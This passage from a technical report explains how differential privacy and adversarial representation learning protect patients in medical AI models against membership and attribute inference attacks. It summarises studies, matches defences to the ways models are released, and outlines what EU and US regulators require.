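In the earlier worked example, the man with COVID-19 had a gradient of (−0.18, 0.18) for the encoder's two weights. His gradients for the task head and the discriminator are (−0.18, −0.18) and (−0.27, −0.27), so the six numbers together have a length of 0.53. With C at 0.25, the software would shrink all six by about half. So when the discriminator's prediction of a patient's sex is badly wrong, that patient contributes less to learning the diagnosis.

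The discriminator's updates must be differentially private even though the hospital discards the discriminator after training, because its weights affect the encoder gradient computed from every record in the batch. If the discriminator trained without noise, removing one patient would change its weights and therefore the gradients of all the other patients. Batch normalisation also breaks the privacy guarantee, because it makes each patient's gradient depend on the other records in the batch. A developer who takes several discriminator steps for each encoder step has to count every step against the privacy budget.

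Networks that generate synthetic records need less noise. *KIPPS* (2024) adds noise only to the discriminator's updates, which the survey *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025) describes as the most common strategy. *GS-WGAN* (2020) adds it to the gradient that passes from the discriminator to the generator. Both approaches work because a generator starts from random numbers and learns about real patients only through the discriminator. An encoder takes patients' records as input, so making only the discriminator private would leave the encoder unprotected.

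Concept erasure has a similar problem because the LEACE formula contains averages computed from patients' representations. A hospital that publishes the formula with a private encoder has to add noise to those averages or compute them from other people's records.

Adding differential privacy to adversarial training doesn't hide attributes more reliably, since the noise probably weakens the discriminator. Each defence also reduces the diagnostic accuracy of the hospital's model.

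### Two attempts with brain scans

The closest clinical experiments come from federated learning, and they use discriminators to hide which hospital a scan came from, not the patient's age or sex. In *Multi-site fMRI Analysis Using Privacy-preserving Federated Learning and Domain Adaptation*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise autism from the brain scans of 370 people at four sites. They also trained a discriminator to tell the sites' representations apart, and added noise to the shared weights and to the representations that left a site.

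| Site | Accuracy, own data only | Federated | Federated, with discriminator | All data pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 60.1% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Michigan | 64.8% | 72.8% | 75.1% | 74.0% |
| Utah | 69.5% | 84.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Los Angeles | 57.1% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.0% |

In Li and colleagues' study, federated training with noise matched pooled training, but the noise was far too small to give meaningful formal protection, with a standard deviation only 1% of that of the weights. They could not calculate how far one patient's data can move the weights, so they assumed a value of 1. Even if that were right, and the weights had a standard deviation as large as 1, the privacy loss μ would be 100 for a single round of sharing, compared with 1.67 for a budget of ε = 8. When they made the noise as large as the variation in the weights, the networks failed.

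*A Privacy-Preserving Domain Adversarial Federated learning for multi-site brain functional connectivity analysis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for autism and Alzheimer's disease. Each local site adds noise to its parameters before uploading them, but the listed training steps don't first limit how much one patient can change those parameters. The central site, which holds the labelled patient data, broadcasts its parameters and training loss without adding noise.

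No clinical study seems to have trained an encoder to hide demographics under a valid differential privacy guarantee and then tested it against both membership inference and attribute inference attacks.

### Adding noise to a censored representation

The best evidence that the two methods help each other comes from work on text. In *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022) rescaled each representation so that the absolute values of its numbers summed to 1. They then added Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to each number and trained a task head and a discriminator on the result. The table shows accuracy on two tasks and the accuracy of a new attacker, a small neural network.

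| | Task: tone of tweets | Attack: race | Task: occupation from biographies | Attack: gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 72.1% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 75.9% |
| Gradient reversal | 75.2% | 88.1% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| Noise | 71.5% | 66.3% | 77.9% | 62.2% |
| Both | 75.2% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 56.9% |

Gradient reversal alone hid nothing about race in the tweets. Noise accounted for most of the drop in the attacker's accuracy on both datasets, and adding the discriminator lowered it by about five more points. For the tweets, that further drop is no larger than the variation between runs. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the higher task accuracy on tweets to a mismatch between the training and test data.

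The differential privacy guarantee covers every attribute, including ones nobody thought to hide, but it requires a lot of noise. In a representation of 100 numbers, the average absolute value after rescaling is 0.01. At ε = 8, the noise added to each number averages 0.25 in absolute value, so the encoder has to concentrate the useful information in very few numbers. The guarantee also covers only one representation. If the hospital sends two versions of the same patient's representation, each with fresh noise, the privacy budgets add up to 2ε.

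This ε is separate from the one for training. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that the training data are public, so a hospital would also need DP-SGD to protect its training data.

They also found a serious error in two earlier papers on private text encoders. Those papers scaled each entry of the representation to between 0 and 1 and assumed that changing the text could change the whole representation by at most 1. The change can be as large as the number of entries, so for a representation with 100 entries, a reported ε of 1 would really be 100.

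### Utility and leakage in federated representation learning

Federated representation learning applies federated training to a shared encoder. *Utility–Leakage Trade-Off for Federated Representation Learning* (Liu, Günlü and colleagues, 2025) adds Laplace noise to the encoder's output but replaces the discriminator with a second decoder. As in the censored autoencoders described earlier, this decoder rebuilds the record from both the representation and the true attribute, so the representation doesn't need to contain the attribute. A weight, β, sets how much the rebuilding counts relative to the main task.

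Their theorem bounds the mutual information between the attribute and the representation by ε. Under local differential privacy, any output is at most e^ε times as likely for one record as it is on average. The logarithm of that ratio is therefore at most ε, and so is its average, which is the mutual information.

The theorem is correct but sets no useful limit at the budgets tested, from 2 to 1,000. Measured with natural logarithms, the uncertainty about an attribute with two values is at most 0.69, so no representation could reveal 2 units about it. The earlier limit on inference advantage under local differential privacy is stronger. If men and women are equally common, an attacker guessing a patient's sex can be right at most 88% of the time at ε = 2, but up to 99.97% at ε = 8.

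Liu and colleagues tested the method with 20 simulated sites on US census data and on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending.

| | Task: income | Attack: gender | Task: reoffending | Attack: race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw data | 85.3% | 83.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Representation of two numbers | 83.9% | 61.4% | 66.9% | 59.8% |
| Representation of four numbers | 83.6% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
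| Two numbers, hiding a second attribute too | 81.3% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 58.9% |

Hiding a second attribute reduced accuracy on both tasks and made gender easier to infer. The gender results make the defence look stronger than it is. About two-thirds of the people in the census data are men, so an attacker who ignored the representation and always guessed "male" would be right more often than all three attacks on the defended representations.

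The simulated sites were also unlike hospitals. Each held 6,000 census records from a training set of 32,561, so the 20 sites must have had many records in common. Real hospitals share fewer patients and differ more from one another. The noise protects only the representations that the finished encoder produces. Liu and colleagues leave defense against attacks on the training updates to other methods, which a developer could add.

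### Matching the defence to the release

If a hospital offers predictions through a controlled service that it runs itself, the people most exposed are training patients with unusual records. The main attack is membership inference, which DP-SGD addresses directly. For a broad cohort, where membership reveals little, a hospital might accept a larger ε or rely on restricted access, a smaller head and shorter training. An HIV clinic should do neither, because membership could reveal a patient's diagnosis. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues describe the choice of privacy budget as a matter of policy, which technical work can inform by measuring the risk and the loss of accuracy at each value. If an outside company runs the service and receives complete records, neither defence protects query patients from that company.

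**Published weights.** Anyone with a copy of a published network can attack it for as long as copies exist. Of the defences discussed here, only DP-SGD with a per-patient rather than per-image guarantee limits membership inference and reconstruction by future attackers. The guarantee must also cover patients in any pretraining data.

Encoders that learn by comparing images (*contrastive* training) need particular care because each record also serves as a comparison for others, so removing one patient can change many gradients. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026) divides the batch into groups, compares records only within a group, and clips each group's gradient. The paper also describes an attack that detects whether an image was used in training by measuring how similarly the encoder represents altered copies of it.

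When a hospital sends representations to an outside server, the patients they describe are exposed because the server's operator can train an attacker to infer their attributes. Encrypting the representations in transit stops eavesdroppers but not the operator. Adversarial training is the natural defence if the hospital can name the attributes it wants to hide and a retrained attacker fails to recover them. Adding noise to each representation puts a formal limit on what it reveals, if the diagnosis remains accurate enough. DP-SGD is also necessary if the operator receives part of the network, because those weights can expose training patients.

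**Embeddings shared for research.** A hospital may share a file of representations, often called *embeddings*, instead of the original scans. Everyone in the file is exposed, whether or not the encoder was trained on their records. An attacker with a patient's X-ray and the same encoder can compute the patient's embedding and look for an exact match. A match reveals that the patient is in the file, along with any diagnosis stored beside the embedding. Training the encoder with DP-SGD doesn't prevent this, and neither does hiding age or sex, because the attacker can apply the same encoder or eraser. The hospital can keep the encoder secret, add noise to each embedding, or restrict the file to approved researchers. It should also hide named attributes.

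When hospitals train a model together, the updates they send expose training patients to the server before there is a finished model to attack. The main attacks are reconstruction and membership inference, but updates can also reveal attributes. *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition in Federated Learning Settings* (2021) found that updates leaked a participant's gender, mostly through the first layer. Differential privacy reduced this leak only with a strict privacy budget, which made the model worse. The paper proposes adversarial training as future work, but the discriminator's updates could also leak the attribute because they come directly from the attribute labels.

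Each hospital therefore has to clip its patients' gradients and add noise before it sends its updates. If four hospitals each add enough noise to protect their own update, the noise in the sum has twice the standard deviation needed to protect the sum alone. *Secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum to the server, lets each hospital halve the standard deviation of its noise, provided that the hospitals don't collude with the server.

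| Release | Who is most exposed | Main attack | Main defence | What else helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions through a controlled service | Training patients with unusual records | Membership inference | DP-SGD | Access control, query limits |
| Published weights | Training patients, including those in pretraining data | Membership inference, reconstruction | DP-SGD with a guarantee per patient | An audit before release |
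| Representations sent to an outside server | Query patients | Attribute inference by a retrained attacker | Adversarial training, or noise on each representation | A contract with the operator |
| Embeddings shared for research | Everyone in the file | Matching a known record, attribute inference | Restricted access, or noise on each embedding | Erasing named attributes, keeping the encoder secret |
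| Training across hospitals | Each hospital's training patients | Reconstruction, membership inference | DP-SGD before updates leave the hospital | Secure aggregation |

Combining the two makes most sense when a hospital publishes an encoder that other hospitals will use to send representations to outside servers. The publishing hospital then needs DP-SGD to protect the patients in its training data, and adversarial training to hide the attributes of patients whose data the other hospitals encode.

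### Access limits and audits

Requiring clinicians to log in reduces the number of possible attackers, and logs help a hospital trace misuse. A query limit makes it harder to test thousands of people, gather representations for training an attacker, or average out noise that the system adds afresh to each answer. A query limit can't protect one targeted patient, since Knolle and colleagues' attack needs only one query about that person.

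Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that Knolle wants developers to assess risk before deployment and then use differential privacy or limit access. He adds that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy.

An audit for membership should score each patient separately. An audit for attributes should include retrained, nonlinear attackers, and it needs accurate labels. In the Oxford study, for example, Rohanian and colleagues counted patients as non-white if they had declined to state their ethnicity, and acknowledge that this was not ideal.

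Researchers test attribute attacks less often than membership inference. Mohammadi and colleagues list 19 evaluations of attacks on medical systems with differential privacy. Nine included membership inference, and only two included attempts to learn a patient's attributes.

AI agents could make audits cheaper. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* gave agents a clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions for four tests, including membership inference. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits correctly, for less than a dollar per audit. The membership test used only four shadow models and reported average accuracy, so it could easily miss a few highly exposed patients. None of the four tests covered attribute inference.

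### What regulators ask

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health and genetic data unless an exception applies. It doesn't cover anonymous information, so a hospital has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed such claims in Opinion 28/2024.

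The EDPB (2024) concluded that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The likelihood of extracting training data from the model, or of obtaining such data through queries, must be "insignificant" for any person in that data, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A low average attack score would not meet this test if a few patients remained exposed. Authorities may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

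The Opinion lists differential privacy as an example of a privacy-preserving technique but sets no value of ε. It does not include adversarial representation learning among its suggested measures, but it recommends testing for both attribute and membership inference. According to the Opinion, passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried, and documentation should cover the threat model, the protective measures, and who tested the model and how.

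These criteria concern people in the training data, so a query patient's representation has to be considered separately. The EDPB notes that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. By that reasoning, a representation that the hospital can link to a patient is probably still personal data, even if it no longer reveals age or sex.

Whether a representation counts as anonymous may depend on who receives it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comment until 30 October. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that, under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on each one's means of identifying people. A server company with no other patient data might then have a stronger case that the representation is anonymous than the hospital that sent it.

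In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule stops restricting health data once a hospital has de-identified them. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two ways to do this, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. *HIPAA De-Identification Standard (45 CFR 164.514(a)-(b))* summarises Safe Harbor as removing 18 categories of identifiers, such as names. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person finds that the risk of identification is very small.

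Neither of the Privacy Rule's routes to de-identification requires differential privacy or adversarial training, though a calculated limit on attacks could support an expert's finding. Sex and ethnicity are not among the 18 categories of identifiers, and removing those identifiers doesn't prevent membership inference. Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda* describes a proposed change to the Privacy Rule, expected in November 2026, that concerns how quickly patients receive their records, not de-identification.

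NIST's guidelines on differential privacy, final since March 2025, help buyers judge vendors' claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. For a network that combines both methods, a hospital should ask whether the stated ε applies to training or to the noise on each representation, whether it covers an image or a patient, and whether the discriminator's updates were also private.
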